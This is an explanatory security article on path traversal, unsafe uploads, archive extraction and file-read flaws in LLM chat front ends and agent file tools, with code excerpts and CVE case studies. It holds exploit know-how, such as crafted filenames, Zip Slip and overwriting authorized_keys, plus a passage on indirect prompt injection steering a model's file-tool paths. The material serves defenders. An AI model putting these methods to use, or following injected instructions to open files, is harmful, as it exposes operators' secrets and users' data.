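# File-handling security flaws in LLM chat and agent interfaces

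## How these interfaces handle files, and how a path can lead outside a folder

People use large language models through a front end, which here means a web, desktop or command-line program, including any part that runs on a server. Most front ends accept attachments and keep chat records on disk. Many also give the model file tools, which are functions it can call to read, write, list or delete files. Each of these features should work only inside an allowed folder, meaning one directory and everything below it.

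Path traversal means getting a program to use a path that leads outside the folder it is supposed to stay within. The standard definition is *CWE-22*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The weakness is far older than language models. GCVE's *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory ('Path Traversal')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 15,947 entries under it, though some may be counted twice because the database merges several sources. Language models add a new source of paths, because a path can now come from a model that has just read a stranger's document.

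### From the browser to the disk

When someone attaches `notes.txt` to a chat, the browser sends the file in a web request, usually in the format that *Returning Values from Forms* (Masinter, 2015) defines. A boundary string separates the parts of the request body. Each part starts with a header that names the form field and, for a file, usually includes a `filename` parameter.

The browser fills in the `filename` parameter from the user's disk, but anyone who can write a short script can send the request without a browser and put any text in that field. Masinter therefore says receiving programs should not use the name blindly and should ignore any directory information in it, and separately warns against accidentally overwriting files. The parameter is also optional, so a server must handle uploads that arrive without a name.

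A library usually parses the request before the application sees it, so the same application code can be safe with one library, or one version of it, and exposed with another. In 2021 developers of the Go programming language noted that its form parser passed on file names with their directory parts intact, contrary to Masinter's rule. They judged that this made the code easy to misuse but created no vulnerability by itself, so they kept the change out of the security releases. Later versions strip the directory part, which broke at least one product whose users uploaded whole folder trees. Its developers needed a while to trace the fault to a Go update.

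Next the server joins the name to its upload folder and writes the bytes to the resulting path. Other programs often process the file after that. In Open WebUI, a front end that people host themselves, the server automatically extracts an upload's text and stores it in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning, so that the model can look them up later. If the operator has chosen an outside service for the extraction, Open WebUI sends it the raw file and its stored name, which is now the file's identifier followed by the original name. Audio files go to a transcription step. Each of these programs receives a name that originally came from the sender, and any of them may build a path from it. OSV's *CVE-2026-44566* (2026) records that old versions of Open WebUI took the name of a prompt attachment from the request without checking it, and Rapid7 reports the same flaw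 for audio files. The project has fixed both.

### From the model to the disk

When a model uses a file tool, it supplies the file's path. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting. The front end sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request to call `read_file` with the argument `notes/monday.txt`. A program opens that file and returns the text, which the model summarizes.

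Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, put the sequence into a formula. From a system prompt *S*, a user prompt *U* and a set of tools *T*, the model's reasoning *r*(*S*, *U*, *T*) produces a choice of function *Fₙ* and its parameters *Fₚ*. Running the function gives an output *O*, from which the model composes its response *R*:

*O* = *Fₙ*(*Fₚ*),  *R* = *ρ*(*r*(*S*, *U*, *T*), *O*)

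The path is part of *Fₚ*, the function's input. The model only writes the path. The program that runs *Fₙ*(*Fₚ*) opens the file with its own permissions, so that program should check the path.

Many tools reach the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguishes the host (the application that contains the model), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server, which offers context and tools and can run on the user's own laptop. The client requests the list of tools, and later sends a `tools/call` message with a tool's name and arguments. Each tool publishes a schema for its arguments. The schema can require that a path be a string, but it gives little protection here because a path that leads outside the allowed folder is also a valid string.

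Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, while client programs should show users the inputs before a call and let them refuse it. This human check is useful, but users may miss a path that leads outside the folder, because some of these paths look ordinary on screen.

The protocol also had a feature called roots, which let a client tell a server which directories mattered. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes them as informational guidance that the protocol does not enforce, so an operator who relied on roots had no confinement unless the server's author had programmed it. The July 2026 revision deprecates roots and lists tool parameters, resource addresses and the server's own configuration as replacements (Model Context Protocol, 2026). With any of these, the server must still check paths itself, as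 the MCP filesystem server does.

MCP encourages clients to pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. But MITRE advises keeping error messages minimal, because a message that discloses a path helps an attacker plan the next attempt. When a file tool refuses a path, it can follow both recommendations by stating that the path lies outside the permitted area without printing where it led.

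In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Gasmi and colleagues call the injection indirect when the text arrives in a tool's output, to distinguish it from instructions an attacker types in directly. In their notation, the text is in *O*. If a project's README asks the reader to open some other file, and the model complies, then the README's author has chosen the next *Fₚ*. The program that receives the call cannot detect this. Gasmi and colleagues ran 3,250 attack scenarios of several kinds against seven models, and most succeeded, but those models are now old and the success rates should not be applied to current ones. A containment check in the file tool works the same way whichever model made the call.

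### How an operating system resolves a path

The operating system follows a path one step at a time. On Linux, the path's first character determines where the search starts, according to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. If the path begins with `/`, it is absolute, and the search starts at the root directory. Any other path is relative, and the search starts at the process's current working directory.

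The system then processes the components between the slashes in order. If a component is a directory, the search moves into it. If it is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another path, the system resolves that path and continues from there. The component `.` means the current directory and `..` means its parent, except at the root, where `..` stays at the root. The last component need not exist, since the program may be about to create it. The canonical path is the resulting absolute path, with no `.`, `..` or symbolic links.

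Suppose the allowed folder is `/srv/chat/uploads`. It contains a file `notes.txt`, a directory `drafts`, and a symbolic link `shared` that points to `/srv/common`. The program joins names to the folder's path with Python's `os.path.join`.

| Name supplied | Path after joining | Canonical path | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/notes.txt` | yes |
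| `drafts/../notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/drafts/../notes.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/notes.txt` | yes |
| `../menu.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/../menu.txt` | `/srv/chat/menu.txt` | no |
| `/srv/common/logo.txt` | `/srv/common/logo.txt` | `/srv/common/logo.txt` | no |
| `shared/logo.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/shared/logo.txt` | `/srv/common/logo.txt` | no |
| `shared/../menu.txt` | `/srv/chat/uploads/shared/../menu.txt` | `/srv/menu.txt` | no |

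A filter that searches for `..` would wrongly reject the second name, which stays inside the folder, and wrongly accept the fifth, which leads outside it without using `..`.

The fourth row surprises many programmers. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `join` discards everything before an absolute segment, so the upload folder is missing from the result. Joining the two strings with a slash would have produced `/srv/chat/uploads//srv/common/logo.txt`, which stays inside the folder.

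In the last row, the system follows the path from the root through `srv`, `chat` and `uploads` to `shared`, which is a link, so it continues from `/srv/common`. The next component, `..`, means the parent of that directory, so the system looks for `menu.txt` in `/srv`. Someone reading only the text would cancel `shared` against `..` and expect `/srv/chat/uploads/menu.txt`. Python's `normpath` gives that same result because it processes the string without checking the disk, while `realpath` resolves links on disk and returns the canonical path.

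Even `realpath` can return a path that still contains links. By default, it stops resolving at the first component that is missing or causes an error, and appends the rest unchanged. This works for an upload, whose file does not exist yet, but it also happens after an "access denied" error, when the unresolved part may contain links. Strict mode raises an exception on any error, including a missing file, so it does not work for new files. Since version 3.14, Python has also offered `ALLOW_MISSING`, which accepts missing files but raises an exception on any other error.

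The containment check then tests whether the canonical path lies inside the canonical path of the allowed folder. It has to compare whole path components, because `/srv/chat/uploads-old` begins with the same characters as `/srv/chat/uploads` but is a different directory.

On Windows, both slashes and backslashes separate path components, and each drive has its own root. When Python's `join` adds a name that begins with a single backslash to a folder path, it keeps the drive letter but drops the folders. Since Python 3.13, `isabs` no longer reports such a name as absolute, so a program that rejects only absolute names would accept it.

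### The permissions of the server process

Even when a path escapes the allowed folder, the operating system opens a file only if the process requesting it has permission. On Linux, each file has three sets of read, write and execute bits for its owner, its group and everyone else. The kernel applies the set that matches the process's user ID. On a directory, the execute bit grants permission to search, which a process needs for each directory it passes through. The superuser, root, bypasses these restrictions.

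A web front end typically runs as one operating-system user, so the kernel checks file access against the same user ID whether a request comes from the administrator's chat account or a guest's. Security notices therefore use "arbitrary file read" or "arbitrary file write" to mean the ability to read or write any file that the server process can. On a typical server, this includes the configuration file with its API keys, the database of accounts and chats, and everyone's uploads.

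A flaw that lets an attacker write files is often worse than one that only lets them read files. MITRE notes that an attacker who can overwrite a program or library may be able to run code, and that deleting or corrupting the right file can stop the product from working. It advises running the software with the lowest privileges the task needs, ideally in an account used for nothing else. A container, or the older `chroot` mechanism, also helps by giving the process a different root directory, which `..` cannot lead above. MITRE rates the effectiveness of such jails as limited, and the server's own secrets are usually inside the jail too. An MCP server that someone starts on a laptop normally runs under that person's account and can reach all of their files.

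### Who the attacker can be

An anonymous visitor can use only what the developers left open to people without an account. If an open address handles files, anyone who can reach the server can try it. A logged-in user can upload files, download them and perhaps trigger file tools. If anyone can register, the two kinds of user differ little in practice.

An attacker may also be a customer with an ordinary account on the same server who wants other customers' files. Process permissions can't prevent this, because one process serves all the customers. Even a perfect check that paths stay inside an allowed folder may not be enough if customers' uploads share that folder. The front end therefore has to check who owns each file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance is similar for handles, the identifiers that a tool gives out for use in later calls. Under that guidance, a handle on a server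 with logins is only a name, and the server should check the caller's authorisation every time.

An attacker can exploit the file tool without contacting the server, by publishing a document that contains an injected instruction or a repository that contains a symbolic link. When somebody points a model at it, the file tool acts with that person's permissions. A prompt injection has to get past the model as well as the path check. An attacker who wants to *read* a file also needs a way to get its contents out of the victim's session, which isn't necessary for writing or deleting one.

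### CWE, CVE, CVSS and advisories

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types, lists path traversal as CWE-22. Two narrower entries fall under it, CWE-23 for relative paths with `..` and CWE-36 for absolute paths, and MITRE asks people classifying a flaw to check whether one of these fits better. CWE version 4.20 lists path traversal as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products.

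MITRE's *CWE-434* covers uploads of dangerous file types that the receiving system processes automatically. The classic case is a script uploaded to a folder where the web server runs scripts. This flaw can occur even when the file is saved in the intended folder. In one of MITRE's examples, the code strips all directory parts from the name, which prevents path traversal, but then stores an executable PHP file where the web server will run it. *CWE-59* covers link following, in which a program opens a name without detecting that it is a link to somewhere else. CWE-61 is a more specific entry under CWE-59 for symbolic links on Unix systems.

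An advisory is a published notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. One flaw can fall under several CWE numbers. Corgea's *Open WebUI Vulnerable to Arbitrary File Upload and Path Traversal*, a copy of an advisory from the security firm KoreLogic, lists both CWE-22 and CWE-434, along with the discoverers, submission date, product, version and route of attack.

A CVE number identifies one published flaw, so that advisories, scanners and software updates can all refer to the same flaw. The year in the number does not reliably show how old the flaw is. KoreLogic submitted CVE-2026-44566 in March 2024, but its CVE record did not appear until May 2026.

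CVSS scores severity from 0 to 10, with a vector that lists the ratings behind the score. OSV gives this flaw 7.3, which is high. According to the vector, the attack works over the network, has low complexity, and requires no privileges or action by another user. Its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability are each rated low. "No privileges" means that an anonymous visitor can carry out the attack. The score would have been lower if the scorer had assumed that an attacker must log in first.

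## Uploads that are written outside the upload folder

In Open WebUI 0.1.105, anyone with an account could write a file to any place on the server where the server process itself could write. Jaggar Henry and Sean Segreti of the security firm KoreLogic found the flaw behind the plus button beside the message box, which attaches a file to a prompt. KoreLogic (2024) prints the handler, the function that runs on the server when the attachment arrives. This is a shortened version with added comments:

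```python
@app.post("/doc")
def store_doc(file: UploadFile = File(...), user=Depends(get_current_user)):
    filename = file.filename                 # text from the sender's request
    file_path = f"{UPLOAD_DIR}/{filename}"   # folder, slash, that text
    with open(file_path, "wb") as f:         # creates or overwrites the file
        f.write(file.file.read())
```

The flaw is in the line that builds `file_path`, which joins the upload folder, a slash and whatever file name the sender supplied. If the name is `../menu.txt`, the path leads to a file in the directory above the upload folder. The next line opens that path for writing without checking that it is inside the upload folder. If a file already exists there, `open` empties it.

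An ordinary browser sends a plain name like `notes.txt`, so the feature works in everyday use and in any test that uploads ordinary files. An attacker doesn't need to know how deep the upload folder is, because extra steps upward stop at the root directory. But the target directory must already exist, because the handler doesn't create missing ones. An absolute path doesn't escape the upload folder, because the code always puts that folder in front of it.

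### Why the login did not help

The handler requires a login. The parameter `user=Depends(get_current_user)` makes the web framework identify the sender before the function runs, and a request without a valid session is rejected. (The CVSS vector for this flaw nevertheless rates it as needing no privileges.) But the lines that build the path and write the file never use `user`, so the sender's identity has no effect on where the file goes. The operating system can't restrict the write by user either, because it checks only the permissions of the account that the server runs under.

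KoreLogic describes two ways to go from writing a file to controlling the machine. The first uses models distributed as pickles, a Python format for saved objects. Loading a pickle can run code that its author put in it, so an attacker could upload a model whose code runs if a program loads it. The second uses SSH, the usual service for logging in to a server remotely. A text file called `authorized_keys` lists the keys that may log in to an account. If the server's account accepts SSH logins, an attacker could upload a version of this file with their own key in it. KoreLogic's own test only placed a harmless text file in the system's temporary directory, which is enough to prove that an upload can be written outside the upload folder.

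KoreLogic lists 0.1.117 as the fixed version, while OSV's *GHSA-9pgh-j74g-qj6m* (2026) lists 0.1.124. OSV's number comes from an entry for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. 0.1.124 may be the earliest version available there, because the list of affected PyPI releases in another Open WebUI advisory also starts with it.

### A file that the server writes and then deletes

Other Open WebUI handlers contained the same line. Taylor Pennington of KoreLogic reported one, now numbered CVE-2026-44565. The advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-j3fw-wc48-29g3* (2026) reproduces, describes audio attachments, as does the official description in OSV's entry for the CVE number. Both descriptions point to the wrong handler, because the advisory's code is from `/ollama/models/upload`, which users use to send model files to Ollama. Ollama is a program that runs models on the operator's own hardware.

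The parts of that code that matter here are these:

```python
file_path = f"{UPLOAD_DIR}/{file.filename}"
with open(file_path, "wb+") as f:    # empties any file already at the path
    for chunk in file.file:
        f.write(chunk)
# the server now sends the contents to Ollama
if response.ok:
    os.remove(file_path)             # deletes the file at the same path
```

Deleting the file makes sense for an ordinary upload, because the server needs it on disk only until Ollama has a copy. If the upload's name leads outside the upload folder, however, the path may belong to a file that already existed. Opening that file with `open` immediately erases its contents. The server then writes the sender's bytes in their place and deletes the file once Ollama accepts the data. Pennington tested this with an empty upload whose name led to a marker file in the temporary directory, and the marker file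 disappeared.

The files most at risk are the front end's own, such as its database of accounts and chats, because the server process needs write access to them to work. An attacker can destroy these files without being able to read them.

The file is not always deleted, though. If Ollama rejects the data, the code raises an exception before calling `os.remove`, and the sender's bytes stay at the path. They also stay if the server can write to the file but not to its directory, since Linux requires write permission on the directory to delete a file. In these cases the flaw is a lasting arbitrary file write, like the one in the attachment handler. Pennington also suggested that someone might send the data slowly and exploit the time before the deletion, but did not test this.

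The function as printed has no `user` parameter. But Pennington's test request included a valid session token, and the advisory's severity rating is based on access from a low-privileged account, so another part of the application may have checked the login.

Audio uploads went through a separate handler that had the same flaw. Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-8060* (2026) confirms that, up to version 0.2.5, the transcription endpoint let any signed-in user upload a file and saved it under the name the user supplied. The issuer has since withdrawn the CVE record discussed on that page, because the record listed only versions 0.3.0 and later, which don't have the flaw. Those versions use a random identifier as the file name and keep only the text after the last dot of the original name. That text can't contain `..`, so at worst a slash in it points to a subdirectory further down.

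The project removed the same mistake from three handlers, in versions 0.1.117, 0.3.0 and 0.6.10. Between these releases, anyone who read about the attachment flaw had a good idea what to search for in the rest of the code.

### ChatDev, libre-chat and LobeHub

OpenBMB's ChatDev is an open-source program in which several model-driven agents work on a task together. According to VulnCheck's *OpenBMB ChatDev*, anyone who could reach the server could write or delete files on it without logging in (CVE-2026-58166). The function `save_upload_file` built the destination path from the file name in the request. The cleanup step after the upload used the same path, so an attacker could also choose which file it deleted.

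Unlike the Open WebUI handlers, this one also accepted absolute paths. That suggests the code joined the folder and the name with a function such as Python's `os.path.join`, which discards the folder when the name is an absolute path. A filter for `..` would not have blocked absolute paths. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, repeats VulnCheck's description word for word and adds no analysis, so its entry isn't a second confirmation.

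The flaw in libre-chat (CVE-2024-52787), a small Python package unrelated to the much better-known LibreChat, is closer to the Open WebUI one. jxfzzzt (2024) explains in *CVE-2024-52787* that the method `upload_documents` used the name of an uploaded file without cleaning it, so a name with `..` in it could lead out of the upload folder. jxfzzzt mentions the system's list of user accounts as a possible target, and both modification and disclosure as possible results. Modifying that list requires a server process with the rights to change it, which usually means one that runs as root. Disclosure would require a further step, because an upload handler only writes files.

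OSV's *CVE-2024-52787* (2024) links to a commit and a pull request that fix the libre-chat code, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1537* (2026) gives 0.0.6 as the last affected release and lists no fixed one. Installing the newest libre-chat package may therefore not bring the fix, and an operator should check that the installed code includes it.

LobeHub's case (CVE-2026-23835) involves a file's size as well as its name. The title of OSV's *GHSA-wrrr-8jcv-wjf5* (2026) refers to a presigned upload, in which the server gives the browser a signed address that works for a limited time, and the browser sends the file straight to a storage service. The front end's own server never handles the bytes, so it has to get the file's details another way. LobeHub got them from a `file.createFile` request, in which the browser filled in the `name` and `size`. A logged-in user could intercept the request and change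 both.

A user could create files at paths the developers had not intended by changing the file name. The advisory classifies this as CWE-73, external control of a file name or path, which is broader than path traversal. The broader category fits because many storage services treat a file's path as a plain label, so a wrong label can put a file among someone else's even if it contains no `..`.

A user could get around the monthly storage quota by changing the declared file size, for example by uploading 1 GB and declaring 10 MB. This causes most of the harm listed in the advisory. The operator pays for unaccounted storage, other people on the same subscription may find that their uploads fail, and backup and malware-scanning systems receive more data than planned. The server could have obtained the file's actual size from the storage service.

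| Upload feature | What the client could set | Login needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI, prompt attachments | file name with `..` | yes | 0.1.117 |
| Open WebUI, audio transcription | file name with `..` | yes | 0.3.0 |
| Open WebUI, model files | file name with `..` | yes | 0.6.10 |
| ChatDev | file name with `..`, or an absolute path | no | commit 4fd4da6 |
| libre-chat | file name with `..` | no, by OSV's rating | commit dbb8e34 |
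| LobeHub | file name and file size | yes | 1.143.3 |

### Where a file may land, and what kind of file it may be

The attachment flaw has two CWE numbers, one for path traversal and one for dangerous file types. These are separate problems, and a developer who fixes one can easily believe that both are fixed. A file's location is safe if its canonical path is inside the upload folder, and its type is safe if no program that later opens it will do anything harmful with the contents.

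KoreLogic's two examples are dangerous for different reasons. An `authorized_keys` file does damage only because of where it is written. It is a few lines of plain text that would pass a malware scan and be useless in the upload folder. A pickled model can be dangerous in the folder where it belongs, if a program loads models from there, so even a perfect containment check would not stop it.

The sender's program supplies both the file name, with its extension, and the declared type, so neither proves what a file is. Pennington's test request for the model upload declared its empty file as a PNG image, and the server still processed it.

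A file's extension is little guarantee of what the file contains, as a flaw in Ghostscript shows. Ghostscript is a widely used program that turns PostScript and PDF files into images. PostScript describes pages, but it is also a programming language, and Ghostscript runs a PostScript file as a program. A restricted mode is supposed to keep such programs from accessing the disk or running system commands. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found a way to switch this protection off from inside a document. The attack document had a name ending in `.pdf`, `.jpg` or `.png`, but image libraries such as ImageMagick and Pillow recognised its contents as PostScript and passed it to Ghostscript.

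pwn.ai confirmed that it could run commands in ten products. The ones that iTnews names are general web, mail and printing software, not chat front ends, but a front end that makes preview images of uploads with the same libraries could hand files on in the same way. Ghostscript 10.08.0 contains the fix. Some Linux distributions have added it to older versions without changing the version number, so the number alone may mislead. For an upload feature, the lesson is that the attack works without any path traversal. The server could have stored the file in the right folder, under a random name, and still have run the attacker's program when it made the preview.

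In Open WebUI 0.3.0 and later, the server chooses the folder and nearly all of the filename for an uploaded audio file, but the extension still comes from the sender. The sender can therefore influence how any program that relies on the extension treats the file.

### Archives need a check of their own

A ZIP or TAR archive contains members, each with its own name and contents. The names can include folders, which is how an archive preserves a folder tree. When a program unpacks the archive, it joins each name to a destination folder and writes the member's contents to the resulting path. Every member is in effect another upload, and whoever made the archive chose its name.

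Suppose someone uploads `skill.zip`, which contains `guide/notes.md` and `../menu.txt`, and the server unpacks it into `/srv/chat/skills`. The name `skill.zip` passes any check, and the server stores the archive in the right place, but `../menu.txt` ends up at `/srv/chat/menu.txt`. Security researchers call this Zip Slip, even when the archive is a TAR file.

For a single upload, the server can keep only the last component of the file name. Doing this to an archive would flatten its folder tree, and if two folders each contained a `readme.md`, one file would overwrite the other. The program therefore has to accept names that include folders and apply the containment check to each one before it writes anything. TAR archives can also contain symbolic links, so a member with a harmless-looking name may be written outside the upload folder through a link that the same archive created earlier.

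LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models, had this flaw in how it handled skills. A skill is a bundle of instructions and files that a model can load for a particular kind of task, and users upload skills to LiteLLM as ZIP archives. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59820* (2026), versions before 1.83.7 did not sufficiently check the file paths inside the archive, so an attacker could craft one that placed files outside the extraction folder. This could let the attacker run code on the server, depending on the configuration and which paths were writable.

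In the LiteLLM case, the attacker needed a login, but a key with access to the ordinary model routes was enough, and an organisation may hand out many of those. LiteLLM wrote the stray files only when it prepared the skill for execution, so a tester who uploaded an archive and checked the disk straight away could have missed the flaw.

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, unpacked TAR archives when a user installed a plugin or a hook. According to OSV's *GHSA-p25h-9q54-ffvw* (2026), it passed the destination to the extraction library as the working directory and did not reject members with `..` or absolute paths. A working directory only sets where relative paths start and doesn't keep files inside that directory. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw.

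The attacker is a plugin author, and the victim has to install the plugin. Plugins usually contain code that will run anyway, so a plugin author gained less from this flaw than an ordinary key holder gained from the LiteLLM flaw. But it did let the plugin author write files elsewhere on the disk during unpacking, before the user could read the archive's contents.

RAGFlow, an engine that searches documents on behalf of a model, can send documents to an outside parsing service, MinerU, and fetch the results as a ZIP file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24770 Detail*, version 0.23.1, and possibly earlier ones, unpacked that file without sanitizing the names of the files inside, which could let an attacker overwrite files on the server and run code there. The attacker would presumably need control over the parsing service, or over the address at which RAGFlow looks for it. That is harder than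 uploading a file, but a program should check an archive from a service the operator chose in the same way as one from a stranger. The project has published a patch.

### Signs that an upload feature has this flaw

The clearest sign of this flaw is source code that uses a name from the request as part of a path. In Python, the name is typically `file.filename`, used in a formatted string, an `os.path.join` call or a `pathlib` expression. JavaScript servers often call the field `originalname`. The feature probably has the flaw if the code neither reduces the name to its last component nor checks where the path leads before writing the file.

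Other values in the request can cause the same problem. DB-GPT, a framework for working with databases through language models, had a containment check for file names, but it built each user's folder path from a user identifier that the client sent in a header. HOL's *CVE-2026-80104* (2026) explains why the check gave no protection in that handler. Suppose uploads belong in `/srv/chat/uploads`, and the client sends `../common` as its identifier. The server then treats `/srv/chat/common` as this user's folder. The check correctly confirms that `notes.txt` lies inside that folder, and the server writes the file outside the uploads folder. Version 0.8.2 fixes this flaw, CVE-2026-73034. When reviewing a containment check, it helps to trace where the folder path comes from as well as the file name. Session identifiers, project names and collection names deserve the same scrutiny.

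Several further signs are worth looking for:

- The stored files have their original names on disk.
- A second upload called `notes.txt` replaces the first. This can happen by accident, and it shows that the sender's name decides the path and that the server overwrites existing files.
- A check searches the name for `..` and does nothing about absolute paths.
- A cleanup step deletes the upload through the same variable that the write used, so a wrong path costs the server an existing file.
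- The code unpacks a whole archive with one call, and neither the program nor the documented behaviour of the library checks the members.
- The server takes a file's size or type from the request and never measures or inspects the file.

None of these proves a flaw by itself. Some form parsers, such as Go's, strip directory parts from the filename, which protects the code as long as they keep doing so. Many front ends save the file under a name the server generated and keep the original name in a database only for display. That is harmless until another feature, such as a download or an export, uses the original name to build a path.

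## Downloads, previews and chat records that expose or delete the wrong file

To download a file, the browser sends a name or identifier, and the server finds the matching file and returns its contents. Previews, chat exports and delete buttons start the same way. The server can expose or delete the wrong file if the request points to a path outside the allowed folder, or to a file inside that folder that belongs to another user.

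### How Chainlit copied any file into a user's session

Chainlit is an open-source framework for building chat applications, with about 700,000 downloads a month. Before version 2.9.4, a logged-in user could read any file that the Chainlit server process could read (CVE-2026-22218). Zaban and Shani (2026) trace the flaw through the code in *ChainLeak*. Their employer, the security firm Zafran, confirmed the flaw in internet-facing applications run by large enterprises.

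In Chainlit, an element is content attached to a message, such as an image or a PDF. If an application creates an element from a `path` on the server, Chainlit copies the file at that path into the user's session files, where the user's browser can download it. If the element has no path, Chainlit writes its `content` to the session files instead.

A custom element displays a small piece of the developer's own interface, such as a form. The browser has to save what the user enters, so Chainlit accepts updates to custom elements over the web. This is a simplified version of the code, with added comments:

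```python
# handles an update sent by the browser
if element_dict["type"] != "custom":
    return {"success": False}
element = Element.from_dict(element_dict)   # keeps every field, path included
await element.update()

# runs later, for elements of every type
if path:
    shutil.copyfile(path, file_path)        # copies the file into the session
```

An attack went like this:

1. The client sent an update for a custom element and added a `path` of its own choosing.
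2. The server confirmed that the type was `custom` and accepted all the other fields unchecked.
3. The shared code found a path and copied that file into the client's session.
4. The server returned an identifier for the copy, which NVD's *CVE-2026-22218* calls the `chainlitKey`, and the normal download route served the copy to anyone in the session who presented it.

Checking containment or ownership on the download route would not have stopped the attack, because by then the server had copied the file to the right place and the copy belonged to the person requesting it. The server needed to reject the path before making the copy.

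Limiting the copying code to files in an allowed directory would be awkward, because a developer may have good reason to show users a file from elsewhere on the server. The risk depends on whether the path came from the developer's code or from the browser. Aikido (2026), a security company, reports that Chainlit now cleans element data supplied by the client before processing it, and lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.9.3 as affected.

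Operators who store their chats also need to add a column to a database table when they upgrade to 2.9.4, according to the release notes that NewReleases republishes. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Chainlit package* lists further Chainlit flaws from 2026, so installing the current release is better than stopping at 2.9.4.

Earlier, in 2024, Chainlit tightened file access in version 1.3.0, and elements stopped displaying in applications with a login. Version 1.3.1 removed the change. In the release notes, listed in NewReleases' *chainlit 1.3.1*, the project warned of possible unauthorised file access and advised against using elements in production until the next release.

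### What an attacker finds on a chat server

Zaban and Shani describe what the file read could reach in a Chainlit installation:

| Where | What it may contain | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | API keys, cloud credentials, the database address, the secret that signs logins | Use those services, or forge a login |
| SQLite database file, if the application uses one | Users, conversations and their metadata | Read everyone's chats |
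| LangChain cache file, if enabled | Every prompt sent to the model, with its response | Read other customers' chats as they accumulate |
| Application source code | The developer's own functions | Look for more flaws |
| The system's `hosts` file | Names and addresses of internal machines | Choose further targets |

Environment variables are settings that a process receives when it starts. Linux presents each process's variables as a file, so a flaw that lets an attacker read files can usually expose these variables too.

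The signing secret is especially valuable because Chainlit uses it to sign the token that proves a user has logged in. Someone who has the secret and a user's identifier, which may be a work email address, can make a valid token for that account. Installing 2.9.4 doesn't change a secret that has already leaked, so an operator who ran an affected version should also replace the secret and the other keys.

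Many applications use the LangChain library to organise their calls to models. LangChain's optional cache stores all users' prompts in one file. Zaban and Shani built a demonstration that read other users' prompts from this file, and noted that reading it at intervals would reveal new conversations.

### How request forgery reached past the disk

Server-side request forgery means getting a server to send a web request to an address the attacker chooses. Chainlit had this flaw in the same update feature (CVE-2026-22219). An element can have a `url` as well as a `path`, and the server accepted both from the browser.

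According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22219* (2026), the flaw affects only installations that use SQLAlchemy, one of several ways Chainlit can save its data. In those installations, the server fetched the address and saved the response through the configured storage service. The client could then request the element and receive a link to the saved response.

An attacker could use the forged request to reach services that accept requests only from inside the operator's network, and the file read could supply those services' names and addresses. On Amazon's cloud, a server can also get temporary credentials from a local metadata service. The older version of that service answers a plain GET request, the only kind this flaw could send. The attacker couldn't use the newer version because it requires headers that they couldn't set.

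The SQLAlchemy code also opened `element.path` directly, so fixing only the session-copying code would probably have left another way to read files. Cleaning the fields when they arrive protects both code paths.

Version 2.9.4 fixes both flaws.

### Why lists of forbidden characters fail

SillyTavern, a self-hosted front end, gives each user a data folder with a `chats` folder inside. Before version 1.17.0, a logged-in user could read or delete files outside `chats` (CVE-2026-34524). The chat export and delete features used the `avatar_url` value from the request to choose a subfolder of `chats`.

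According to GCVE's *GHSA-VPRR-Q85P-79MF* (2026), a validator first checked that value, rejecting slashes and null bytes and accepting everything else. A null byte is a character with the value zero. Programs written in C treat it as the end of a string, so a check and a file operation can use different names for the same input.

Rejecting slashes limits the value to a single path component, which can still be `..`. Suppose Anna's chats are in `/srv/chat/data/anna/chats`. Joining that folder with `..` gives `/srv/chat/data/anna`, where SillyTavern keeps her `secrets.json` and `settings.json`. The file name was in a separate field of the request, so the attacker didn't need a slash. The export feature would return the file, and the delete feature would remove it.

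The missing slash limited the damage because the attacker couldn't chain several `..` in that field and so could move up only one level. That folder was still inside the data folder of the account that sent the request, so this flaw alone did not expose Anna's files to Ben's account. GCVE still calls the risk significant where several people use a server or can reach it remotely.

A list of forbidden characters fails because the operating system interprets each path component as a whole. Dots are harmless in `notes.v2.txt` and `notes..txt`, but a component that is just `..` means the parent directory. Adding `..` to the list would fix this case but not absolute paths, links or encoded names. A list written for Linux may also omit the Windows backslash.

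Removing bad characters instead of rejecting them creates a different problem. SillyTavern's feature for deleting an extension first checked that the name was not empty, then passed it to a library that cleans file names. GCVE's *GHSA-886Q-F44J-H6WH* (2026) explains what happened to the name `.`:

1. The name contained a character, so it passed the check for an empty name.
2. The library turned `.` into an empty string, as its documentation describes.
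3. Joining the extensions folder with an empty string gave the extensions folder itself.
4. The server deleted that folder and everything in it.

The reporter, who uses the name Jormungandr, tested this on version 1.17.0, the release that fixed the `avatar_url` flaw. The default configuration did not require a login. Four other extension features used the same pattern. Version 1.18.0 fixes this flaw (CVE-2026-44650).

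The path here was the allowed folder itself, which counts as inside the folder. A containment check for a delete feature therefore has to reject the folder itself as well as anything outside it. Jormungandr's suggested fix does this by requiring the path to begin with the folder's full path followed by a separator. It also checks whether the name is empty after cleaning.

### A preview that reveals whether a file exists

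A server can leak information about a file without returning any of its contents. SillyTavern used one function to serve character pictures, backgrounds, avatars and users' files. Corgea's *SillyTavern* includes the code, shortened here with comments added:

```javascript
const filePath = decodeURIComponent(req.params[0]);
const exists = fs.existsSync(path.join(directory, filePath)); // any path
if (!exists) return res.sendStatus(404);
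return res.sendFile(filePath, { root: directory });           // checks the folder
```

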